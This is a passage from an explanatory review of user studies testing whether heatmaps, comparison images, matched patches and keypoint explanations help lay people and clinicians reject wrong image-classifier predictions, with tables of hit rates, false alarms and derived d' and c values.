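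The researchers ran the experiment once with pictures from all over ImageNet and once with Stanford Dogs, a subset with 120 breeds. Most people know what a balloon looks like, but few can tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog. After quality checks, 161 lay people remained in the ImageNet experiment and 159 in the dog experiment, with at least 30 for each display. Each person used only one of five displays:

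- the label and confidence score alone;
- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- the same with a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score for the label as high as possible;
- the same with a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the same with three comparison images, the training pictures of the predicted class that the classifier treated as most similar.

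The eye-catching-object heatmap works like a placebo. If it helps as much as Grad-CAM, the benefit doesn't come from information about the classifier.

Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random example images of it. Because even the participants who got no explanation had these images, the experiment may understate what comparison images would add to a bare label. Participants answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 without it. Ten of the 40 were attention checks, and only the other 30 counted.

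The researchers drew on 450 images for each experiment: 150 ordinary images that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled incorrectly, and 150 adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Two-thirds of the labels in the pool were therefore wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see.

#### Hits and false alarms

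The supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports people's accuracy on the ordinary pictures separately for correct and wrong predictions. The d' and c values in the table come from these figures by the same conversion as in the earlier table for *HIVE*, so they are again approximate.

| Pictures and display | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, score only | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 | 0.39 |
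| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, Extremal Perturbation | 60.3% | 13.3% | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, eye-catching object | 60.4% | 16.2% | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, comparison images | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Dogs, score only | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Dogs, Extremal Perturbation | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
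| Dogs, eye-catching object | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Dogs, comparison images | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

On ImageNet, neither Grad-CAM nor Extremal Perturbation helped people catch more errors. Grad-CAM users caught slightly fewer than people who saw only the score, and their small advantage in d' came entirely from fewer false alarms. People who saw comparison images did best, catching a 2.5 percentage point higher share of errors with fewer false alarms.

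With dogs, every group missed more than half of the errors, and sensitivity (d') was at most 0.50. Grad-CAM barely changed sensitivity and made people slightly more likely to accept predictions. Extremal Perturbation and comparison images moved the criterion much further, from 0.44 to 0.63, and lowered the hit rate by about nine points. People with the eye-catching-object heatmap caught the most errors but also raised the most false alarms, and their d' was no higher than that of people without any heatmap.

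Nguyen and colleagues tested whether differences in overall accuracy, including on adversarial images, were statistically significant. On ImageNet, people with comparison images averaged 76.08%, significantly better than those with Grad-CAM (72.58%) or the eye-catching-object heatmap (72.06%). The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people who saw only the score averaged 61.71%. People did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation (56.67%) and comparison images (57.20%), but not with Grad-CAM (60.56%). The experiment is good evidence that some visual explanations can make people worse at reviewing look-alike classes, but weaker evidence that Grad-CAM does.

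#### Persuasive heatmaps on hard pictures

Explanations reduced error detection most when the classifier was confidently wrong. The researchers counted a misclassified picture as hard if the classifier's confidence was 80% or more, so the score itself encouraged people to accept the label. On hard, misclassified dogs, people who saw only the score caught 25.9% of the errors, compared with 19.6% with Grad-CAM, 18.8% with comparison images and 15.2% with Extremal Perturbation. People also did best without an explanation on the adversarial dogs.

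In one picture, the classifier labelled an Eskimo dog a malamute. Both real heatmaps often covered the dog's whole face in such cases, and the researchers thought this made the wrong label more persuasive. Because a face is a sensible place to look, the heatmap gives the reviewer no reason to doubt the label, yet it doesn't highlight any feature that separates the two breeds. The comparison images were no better here, because they showed malamutes, which look very much like Eskimo dogs.

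The heatmap of eye-catching objects covered the entire dog or even something irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people distrusted the classifier because the heatmap looked poor, and so rejected more labels, including some wrong ones. But a different program produced the heatmap, so its poor quality was no reason to distrust the classifier, even when doing so led people to the right answer.

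Comparison images worked better on ImageNet because its classes often differ in ways anyone can see. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the three lorikeets beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap would have marked the bird whether or not the label was correct. Comparison images also helped people accept correct labels for odd pictures, such as a partly hidden African hunting dog. They were not the best display for ImageNet pictures that the classifier labelled with medium confidence, but about 63% of the misclassified pictures the researchers re-examined in that group had debatable official labels.

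#### Why heatmaps seemed to help on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if each kind of picture appeared as often as it does in the full datasets. They compared these estimates with a simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence score and rejects the rest. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people shown only the score 84.79%, and people shown Grad-CAM 88.77%, an apparent gain of about four points from the heatmap.

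With the same weighting, the supplement's detailed figures give a hit rate of about 62% without the heatmap and 61% with it, while the false-alarm rate fell from about 9% to 3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from easy pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence but that people without a heatmap sometimes rejected. The eye-catching-object heatmap, which contains no information about the classifier, reached about 87% overall, so it provided more than half of the gain.

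In the same calculation for dogs, people with comparison images scored highest at 82.88%, ahead of the confidence rule at 81.14% and people with only the score at 76.45%. But they caught only about 29% of the wrong labels, while people with only the score caught 37%. They scored higher overall because they rejected about 6% of the correct labels instead of 15%, and correct labels are far more common than wrong ones. A manager would therefore choose comparison images to get the most correct decisions, but not to catch errors.

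#### Automatic scores and expert users

Researchers usually compare heatmap methods using automatic scores, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. Nguyen and colleagues tested three of these scores, all of which reward a heatmap for covering the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its strongest point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The other two measure how much the coloured region overlaps that box.

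None of the scores predicted how well people did. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. *HIVE* found similar results with its own scores. However, Nguyen and colleagues calculated these correlations only for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The correlations show that neat heatmaps barely help people confirm a correct label, but not whether they make a wrong label harder to reject. The persuasive dog faces suggest that they might.

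Familiarity with heatmaps doesn't seem to have helped much when Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five of them judged 30 ImageNet pictures each with Grad-CAM heatmaps and averaged 68.00%. The other six used comparison images and averaged 76.67%. Both figures are close to those of the lay participants. But the groups are too small for firm conclusions, and no expert worked without an explanation. The participants were also experts in AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts in the pictured subjects, such as dog breeders, would do with the same heatmaps.

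### Guessing the classifier's mistake

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users*, asked whether heatmaps help people understand an error they already know about. They showed online workers an ImageNet picture with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misclassified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. The other four were random labels from the 1,000 in the collection, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

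Half of the answers came from workers who also saw five heatmaps for each picture. Three of the heatmaps masked all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps of influential pixels.

In the first experiment, people chose correctly 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without them. The difference is hard to interpret because the two conditions used different pictures and most workers took part in both. Errors between look-alike objects, which turned out to be the easiest kind to guess, made up 47 of the 100 pictures without heatmaps and 28 of the 100 with them.

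Shen and Huang removed both problems in their second experiment by using the same 200 new pictures in both conditions and keeping the two groups of workers apart. Workers with heatmaps were right 63% of the time and workers without them 73%, a significant difference. Shen and Huang had sorted the pictures by the apparent cause of the error, and the effect of the heatmaps varied between these categories.

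| Apparent cause of the error | Pictures | With heatmaps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the object considered | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| A different object in the picture chosen | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Similar appearance | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Background or context | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Official label doubtful | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the losses for similar appearance and for background were statistically significant. Someone without a heatmap can ask what else the object looks like, which is often what the classifier confused it with. Five heatmaps may draw attention away from this strategy, which would explain the loss for similar appearance.

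The result for background errors is more surprising, since a heatmap should be most useful when the evidence lies outside the object. One example was a bathroom that the classifier labelled "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. Müller's review generally found heatmaps helpful for such errors, and Shen and Huang's result isn't strong evidence against that pattern because it covers only 18 such pictures. They also acknowledged that showing all the heatmaps together could have made each one less effective, and suggested that the methods may work poorly on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

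In the stricter experiment, people understood the classifier's mistakes better from the picture alone than with a heatmap. This weakens one argument for heatmaps, that people who can see where a classifier found its evidence will understand how it fails. The experiment did not measure what share of wrong predictions reviewers catch.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Online workers have little at stake and often know little about the pictures. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

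Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomized whether the predictions came with image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| AI shown | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
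| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, which was not a significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

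According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heatmaps should work best in this situation, because the error has a location and the reviewer knows that bones are the wrong place to look for pneumonia. Yet the explanations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. The clinicians may have missed the highlighted region, or noticed it and trusted the prediction anyway, and diagnostic accuracy alone can't show which. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, too few to learn much from, whereas an auditor who studies many heatmaps from one model has a better chance of spotting a repeated fault.

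More recent evidence from medicine is also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second gain was not significant. Because the heatmaps always came last, the extra 0.8 points could reflect more time with the scans. The overall average also can't show whether the heatmaps helped on the scans that the AI got wrong.

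## Do comparison images and matched patches help people reject wrong predictions?

A heatmap marks a region of the image, but the reviewer has to guess what the classifier detected there. A comparison image shows what the classifier matched the bird to, so the reviewer can check whether the two look alike. Designers have used whole images, learned parts and matched patches for these comparisons.

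The results are mixed. Plain comparison images tend to make people accept more labels when the classes look alike. Boxes around matched patches, or images of rival classes, lead people to reject more labels, including correct ones.

### Whole images and learned parts

The simplest design shows the new image's nearest neighbours. A network turns every image into a long list of numbers, and software finds the training images whose numbers are closest. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) assigns the most common label among the k closest images, so the neighbours on the screen are part of the decision. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, by contrast, an ordinary network chose the label before software looked up the three neighbours.

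KMEx, introduced in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023), groups the training images of each class into clusters, stores the cluster centres as prototypes, and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. It displays the prototypes with heatmaps.

ProtoPNet learns a set of prototype parts for each class, usually ten per bird species, and ties each one to a patch of a training photograph. It scores a new image by how strongly each class's prototypes appear in it. PIP-Net trains the network so that each channel responds consistently to one kind of part, and the display draws boxes around the matching parts. Both models gave up some accuracy to provide these explanations. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 81.1% for ProtoPNet and 82.0% for PIP-Net on CUB birds, against 85.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 network. Later prototype models closed that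 gap, and one reached 87.0%.

Better accuracy doesn't make a display better at exposing errors. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds prototypes to trained classifiers without changing the labels they assign. Its module rearranges the channels so that each responds mainly to one pattern. The display shows training images where that pattern is strongest, with yellow boxes around it. Online workers, 60 for each image collection, were asked whether the model's prediction was right.

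On birds, the workers rejected 29.4% of the wrong predictions and 38.9% of the correct ones, which is worse than chance (d' ≈ −0.26). On ImageNet, the rates were 44.7% and 36.3% (d' ≈ 0.22). An earlier prototype method, InfoDisent, did better on birds, with rates of 42.7% and 19.3%. Borycki and colleagues acknowledged that people struggled to identify incorrect predictions. Their comparison figures for Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet match those in *HIVE*, so they probably come from different participants and images, and small differences between the methods mean little.

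### From fifty candidates to five pairs of patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that retrieve whole images and then compare them with the new image patch by patch. Like a kNN classifier, both first retrieve the 50 training images closest to the new image, using the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 produces for each image. They then divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, score each candidate on only five pairs of patches, and reorder the 50 candidates by score. The prediction is the most common label among the top 20.

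EMD-Corr finds the five pairs by comparing all 49 patches of one image with all 49 of the other, 2,401 pairs in total. EMD stands for Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one heap of earth into another. Here the "earth" is importance. Each patch gets a weight according to how similar it is to the other image as a whole, and the software looks for the cheapest way to move the weights of the new image onto those of the candidate. Moving weight between two dissimilar patches costs more. If dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of patch i in the new image and patch j in the candidate, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of weight moved between them, the software chooses the amounts that minimise

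cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

It keeps the five pairs with the largest fᵢⱼ and sums dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ over them to get the candidate's distance from the new image.

CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. A separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, first assigns each of the 49 patches a counterpart in the candidate. The software then discards patches that have little similarity to the candidate as a whole. From the rest, it picks the five pairs whose patches are most alike, and their combined similarity is the candidate's score.

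The reviewer sees up to five neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes around five patches in each and around the matching patches in the new image. In preliminary trials, nine or more pairs of patches made the display too dense to interpret, and three pairs gave too little information.

One test image showed an ibex, a wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky. The kNN labelled it "parachute" because its neighbours were parachutes in similar skies. CHM-Corr matched mostly patches on the animal and labelled the image correctly. The five pairs determine the new order, so the boxes faithfully show what the classifier used at that step, but not why those 50 candidates were retrieved.

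| Model accuracy | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet with a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
| CUB birds | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |

The new classifiers were slightly less accurate on ordinary images and more accurate on manipulated ones, though the plain kNN already achieved most of that gain. They were also much slower. ResNet-50 took about nine seconds for 1,000 bird images, while CHM-Corr's re-ranking step alone took nearly two hours.

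Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the five automatic patches with five body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail. CHM-Corr's accuracy on birds fell to about 81.5%, even though some of the automatic patches lay on the background.

### Reviewing with and without the boxes

For the human study, Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people online and admitted only those who made no mistakes on a short qualifying test. They analysed 354 submissions for ImageNet and 355 for birds, roughly 60 per display. Each person saw 30 images, drawn from a pool in which half of the labels were wrong, and answered yes or no to whether each label was correct.

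Before each question, as in the 2021 experiment, all participants looked at typical images of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for birds. Everyone then saw the label and a confidence score. The ResNet-50 group saw nothing more, and the kNN group saw up to five neighbours. Two groups saw the neighbours and boxes from EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr, and another two saw the same neighbours with the boxes hidden.

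The appendix to *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* gives people's accuracy separately for correct and wrong predictions. The table converts those figures to approximate d' and c values, using the same method as the earlier tables.

| Images and display | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no explanation | 70.3% | 7.9% | 1.94 | 0.44 |
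| ImageNet, kNN | 56.2% | 5.5% | 1.76 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 59.8% | 5.3% | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, EMD-Corr | 63.1% | 6.4% | 1.86 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 58.7% | 4.0% | 1.97 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, CHM-Corr | 59.8% | 5.4% | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| Birds, no explanation | 41.2% | 10.2% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Birds, kNN | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Birds, EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35.4% | 7.1% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
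| Birds, EMD-Corr | 50.3% | 15.1% | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Birds, CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Birds, CHM-Corr | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 | 0.50 |

#### More scepticism about birds

On birds, both groups with boxes did significantly better than every group without them, and they also caught the most errors. People with CHM-Corr's boxes averaged 69.72% accuracy overall and people with EMD-Corr's boxes 67.64%, compared with 65.50% for people without an explanation and 64.75% for the kNN group.

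Showing versus hiding the boxes gives the cleanest comparison because the classifier stays the same. With CHM-Corr, the boxes raised the hit rate from 38.8% to 53.5% but nearly doubled the false-alarm rate, and d' did not change. With EMD-Corr, d' fell slightly. The boxes made people more willing to reject labels, but not noticeably better at telling wrong labels from correct ones.

Extra scepticism helps more in a test where half of the labels are wrong than in ordinary use. CHM-Corr labels about 833 of 1,000 birds correctly. At the rates in the table, showing the boxes would lead reviewers to catch about 25 more errors but also to reject about 56 more correct labels, and the share of right decisions would drop from roughly 84% to 81%. That could still be worthwhile where a missed error would do serious harm.

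Nguyen and colleagues suspected that people rejected more labels partly because some boxes lay on the background or on uninformative patches. If so, the boxes made the classifier look unreliable, much as the eye-catching-object heatmap did in the 2021 experiment. This time the doubt had a basis, because the classifier had used those patches.

They also thought that re-ranked neighbours gave people more varied evidence. Both the kNN and CHM-Corr mislabelled one bird of the genus *Sayornis* as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN's neighbours accepted the label, but all three who saw CHM-Corr's neighbours and boxes rejected it. However, variety alone can't explain the main result, because people who saw the re-ranked neighbours without boxes still missed more than 60% of the errors.

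#### Confident mistakes

The gap between CHM-Corr and no explanation is harder to interpret, because the two groups reviewed different classifiers that made different mistakes. In trials with a wrong bird label, ResNet-50 users saw a confidence of 75% or more 39% of the time, compared with 6% for CHM-Corr users. When the appendix breaks the results down by confidence, most of the gap between CHM-Corr and no explanation disappears.

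| Wrong bird labels rejected, by confidence shown | No explanation | kNN | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 75.0% | 52.0% | 76.7% |
| 35% to 75% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 50.9% |
| 75% or more | 23.7% | 12.7% | 16.2% |

So the boxes' apparent advantage over no explanation may come more from the lower confidence scores shown beside them than from the boxes themselves. Plain nearest neighbours look worse in this breakdown, as people caught fewer errors with them at every level of confidence. The groups still saw different images, so neither conclusion is firm. But the nearest-neighbour result fits the 2021 findings for dogs, where comparison images also lowered the hit rate.

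On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people without any explanation caught the most errors and were the most accurate overall, at 81.56%. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which three nearest neighbours helped with ImageNet pictures, but every group in that experiment reviewed the same classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the software accepted the most confident labels automatically and people reviewed only the rest. On ImageNet, this combination beat the classifier alone by 2.53 percentage points with CHM-Corr and by 2.52 with ResNet-50 and no explanation, so almost all of the gain came from dividing the work. On birds, the gains were 0.77 points with CHM-Corr and 0.07 with ResNet-50 and no explanation.

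### Letting people choose the patches

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents CHM-Corr++, a tool that lets reviewers pick better patches if they think the classifier matched the wrong ones. The user clicks on squares of the 7 by 7 grid, and the classifier runs again with only those patches and shows its new label and matches. In one case, it labelled a Northern Cardinal "Summer Tanager" from patches of the body, then switched to "Cardinal" when the user added the beak.

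Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original label. Half of the 600 bird images in the pool had wrong labels.

| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | 60.13% | 85.21% | 72.68% |
| Patches chosen by the user | 59.39% | 86.79% | 73.57% |

The overall difference was not significant, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest one. Users of the interactive version did try it, requesting about two new predictions per image.

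When the classifier kept its wrong label after the user had picked new patches, people rejected that label only 52.55% of the time. When it switched to the right species, they rejected the original label 65.43% of the time, which means they still accepted the wrong answer in about a third of cases with the right one on the screen. Seeing the classifier repeat a mistake seems to reassure people, although a second answer from the same program is hardly independent evidence.

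Nguyen and colleagues offered two reasons for the lack of improvement. Birds in this collection are usually large and centred, so the classifier rarely needs help finding them. CHM-Corr also often stays wrong whichever patches it uses. Their tool might help more with cluttered scenes, which they did not test.

### Comparison images for physicians

Physicians have subject knowledge that lay reviewers of bird images lack. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two. The physicians were randomly assigned to two groups. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the advised diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

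When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images, a significant difference. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, and the difference was not significant. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit of either display.

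Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, and they agreed with it more readily whether it was right or wrong. The comparison images slowed them down without reliably helping them find errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice, so the ratings again did not reflect how the display affected decisions.

These percentages measure final diagnoses, so a physician who rejected the wrong advice and then chose another wrong diagnosis would count as a failure. The true rate of rejecting wrong advice may therefore have been higher. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either display was better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes and picked the comparison X-rays by hand, and a real system's choices might look less sensible.

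### Adding the rival classes

The physicians saw a comparison image only for the diagnosis that the AI proposed. The kNN and CHM-Corr displays also showed neighbours only from the predicted class, which may explain much of the tendency to accept the AI's predictions.

The software picks those neighbours because they resemble the new image. The CUB training set has about 30 photographs of each species, so a search among the House Wrens will usually find a small brown bird in a similar pose, even when the new photograph shows a Marsh Wren. The likeness is strong whether the prediction is right or wrong, and the reviewer has no reference photograph of a Marsh Wren for comparison.

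In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen and colleagues tested a correction that shows one neighbour from each of the classifier's five most probable classes, instead of five from the top class. Sixty lay people from the researchers' institution each judged 30 bird labels; 33 saw neighbours from the top class and 27 saw neighbours from five classes.

| Neighbours shown | H | F | d' | c |
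|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 22.3% | 9.0% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| One from each of five classes | 49.3% | 20.2% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both more than doubled. Sensitivity (d') also rose, which it did not with the boxes in the 2022 study. But most of the increase in hits came from people being more willing to reject labels in general. If their criterion had shifted by the same amount with no gain in d', they would have caught about 45% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 24% of the correct labels.

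The reported rise in overall accuracy, from 54.55% to 64.58%, slightly overstates the benefit of the new display. The group that saw neighbours from one class happened to receive more wrong labels than correct ones, and they were much worse at judging wrong labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and wrong labels equal weight, rose by about eight points instead of ten.

As with the boxes, the benefit depends on how often the classifier is wrong. This one labelled 88.59% of birds correctly, so for every 1,000 birds, showing the rival classes would help people catch about 31 more errors but also cause about 99 more false alarms. The researchers warned that the extra options could undermine people's confidence, especially when decisions are urgent and the stakes are high.

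Rival classes can help only if the right one is among them. ResNet-50, on which the researchers built their classifier, ranked the right species first for about 86% of the birds and in its top five for 97.5%. When its top prediction was wrong, the right species was among the next four about four times out of five. A reviewer of the mislabelled wren would probably see a Marsh Wren in the row, but nothing on the screen would point to the eyebrow.

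Software can also make the comparison before anyone reviews the label. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two images show the same class, then multiplied the classifier's confidence in each class by the second network's score for that class's nearest neighbour. ResNet-50 had labelled one Lazuli Bunting "Indigo Bunting" with 57% confidence. The second network scored the image 0.00 for Indigo Bunting and 0.98 for Lazuli Bunting, which moved the correct label to the top. Accuracy on birds rose from 85.83% to 88.59%. Participants in the experiment reviewed this improved classifier's labels, so many of the errors that a comparison with rival classes can expose had already been corrected.

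## How do keypoint explanations work, and do they help people catch errors?

Keypoint explanations show each matched patch as a dot, and the classifier predicts the class with the most matches. In the user study published with the method, people found the matches convincing and fairly easy to understand, but they also accepted about two-thirds of the wrong predictions.

### From photograph to vote

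Wickstrøm and colleagues published Keypoint Counting Classifiers (KCCs) in December 2025 as a way to turn an existing network into an explainable classifier without further training. The network has to be a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into a grid of small squares and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. In a well-trained transformer, squares that show the same body part get similar tokens even in very different photographs. KCCs use that similarity to match parts:

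1. A foreground mask separates the bird from the background.
2. The software divides the bird into segments. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried eight and 12 per picture.
3. The centre of each segment becomes a keypoint.
4. The software averages the tokens inside the segment, which gives each keypoint a single list of numbers, its vector.
5. It compares these vectors with those of the keypoints on stored reference pictures and keeps only the pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours.
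6. It counts the remaining matches for each class and predicts the class with the most.

The classifier stores ten reference pictures per class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. Comparing a new picture with all of them takes a lot of memory, so the classifier compares it with only the closest few.

The fifth step measures similarity by the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

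The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Two keypoints are mutual nearest neighbours if each is the other's closest match. A dot on the bird's breast may be most similar to a dot on some reference wing, but if that wing is more similar to the new bird's own wing, the software drops the pair. The final score of a class is its share of the matches that are left:

score(class) = matches with that class / all matches

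Suppose the new photograph shows a Marsh Wren, and the software places eight keypoints on it, six of which have a mutual match.

| Keypoint on the photograph | Closest reference keypoint | Mutual? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | House Wren bill | Yes | House Wren |
| Wing | House Wren wing | Yes | House Wren |
| Tail | House Wren tail | Yes | House Wren |
| Feet | House Wren feet | Yes | House Wren |
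| Head, with eyebrow | Marsh Wren head | Yes | Marsh Wren |
| Back | Marsh Wren back | Yes | Marsh Wren |
| Breast | House Wren wing | No | None |
| Belly | House Wren feet | No | None |

House Wren wins by four votes to two (67% to 33%). The prediction is wrong, even though every match joins the same body part on two birds. A birder would care most about the head match, but it counts no more than the feet. If it counted for four votes, Marsh Wren would win by five to four.

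Wickstrøm and colleagues give each keypoint's vote equal weight so that a reader only has to count votes. They accept that some keypoints matter more, such as a beak shape unique to one species, but argue that a weight with no obvious meaning would make the decision harder to follow. Equal weights are reasonable for someone who wants to retrace the classifier's steps, but they work less well for a reviewer who wants to know whether the answer is right, because the count doesn't show which votes deserve attention.

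Whether reviewers notice the error also depends much on whether they see the losing votes. If the screen shows only the four House Wren matches, nothing looks wrong. Showing the two Marsh Wren matches as well would at least reveal that the picture also matched another species, including at the head. Wickstrøm and colleagues name both the winner and the runner-up in their published examples. In one, the classifier correctly labelled a picture Fox Sparrow, and the runner-up was Ovenbird.

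KCCs don't need hand-marked parts, unlike the CHM-Corr variant in which Nguyen and colleagues compared fixed body parts. KCCs can therefore also be used for cars and pets, but a segment may not match anything in a bird guide.

### What the format costs in accuracy

The fairest comparison is with KMEx, the prototype method that also works without training but compares whole pictures instead of parts. Wickstrøm and colleagues ran both methods on DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels, and CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions.

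| Test images | KMEx, DINOv2 | KCC, DINOv2 | KMEx, CLIP | KCC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.0% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| Cars | 59.4% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 64.0% |
| Pets | 94.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 75.4% |

With DINOv2, counting keypoints lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on birds, 14.6 on cars and 4.0 on pets. A reviewer would therefore have 28 more wrong labels to find in every 1,000 bird images and 146 more in every 1,000 car images. With CLIP, counting keypoints lowers accuracy by 3.4 points on birds and 4.3 on cars, but does not lower it on pets.

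The keypoint method's accuracy on cars depends heavily on the underlying network. Switching from DINOv2 to CLIP raises it by 19 points, more than switching to KMEx does. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that classes with very specific features still need supervised training, and ViT-NeT, a trained classifier they compared, reached 93.6% on cars. A KCC with DINOv2 misclassifies more than half of the cars, so its practical use is limited to subjects like birds and pets, where the network already separates the classes well without further training.

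### Fifty-one people, three displays

The user study compared keypoints with PIP-Net's boxes and KMEx's heatmaps. It used the agreement task from *HIVE*, again with the class names hidden. The 51 participants knew a fair amount about AI (3.66 on a five-point scale) but little about birds (1.51). They all heard a short lecture on the three methods before they began.

The researchers prepared six correct and six wrong predictions for each method, drawn from the same classes so that no method was tested on easier birds. Each participant judged three random examples per method, with the methods in random order. On scales from 1 to 4, they rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct, whether they agreed with the matches or the heatmap, and how easy the explanation was to understand. A confidence rating of 1 or 2 counted as rejecting the prediction, and a 3 or 4 as accepting it.

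The published results list "agreement" rates for correct and for wrong predictions. For wrong predictions, "agreement" means the share that people correctly judged to be wrong (the hit rate), not the share of people who went along with the classifier.

| Display | Correct predictions recognised | Wrong predictions recognised (H) | F | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints (KCC) | 88.16% | 35.06% | 11.84% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 61.6% |
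| Heatmaps (KMEx) | 85.71% | 35.53% | 14.29% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 60.6% |
| Boxes (PIP-Net) | 77.92% | 46.05% | 22.08% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 62.0% |

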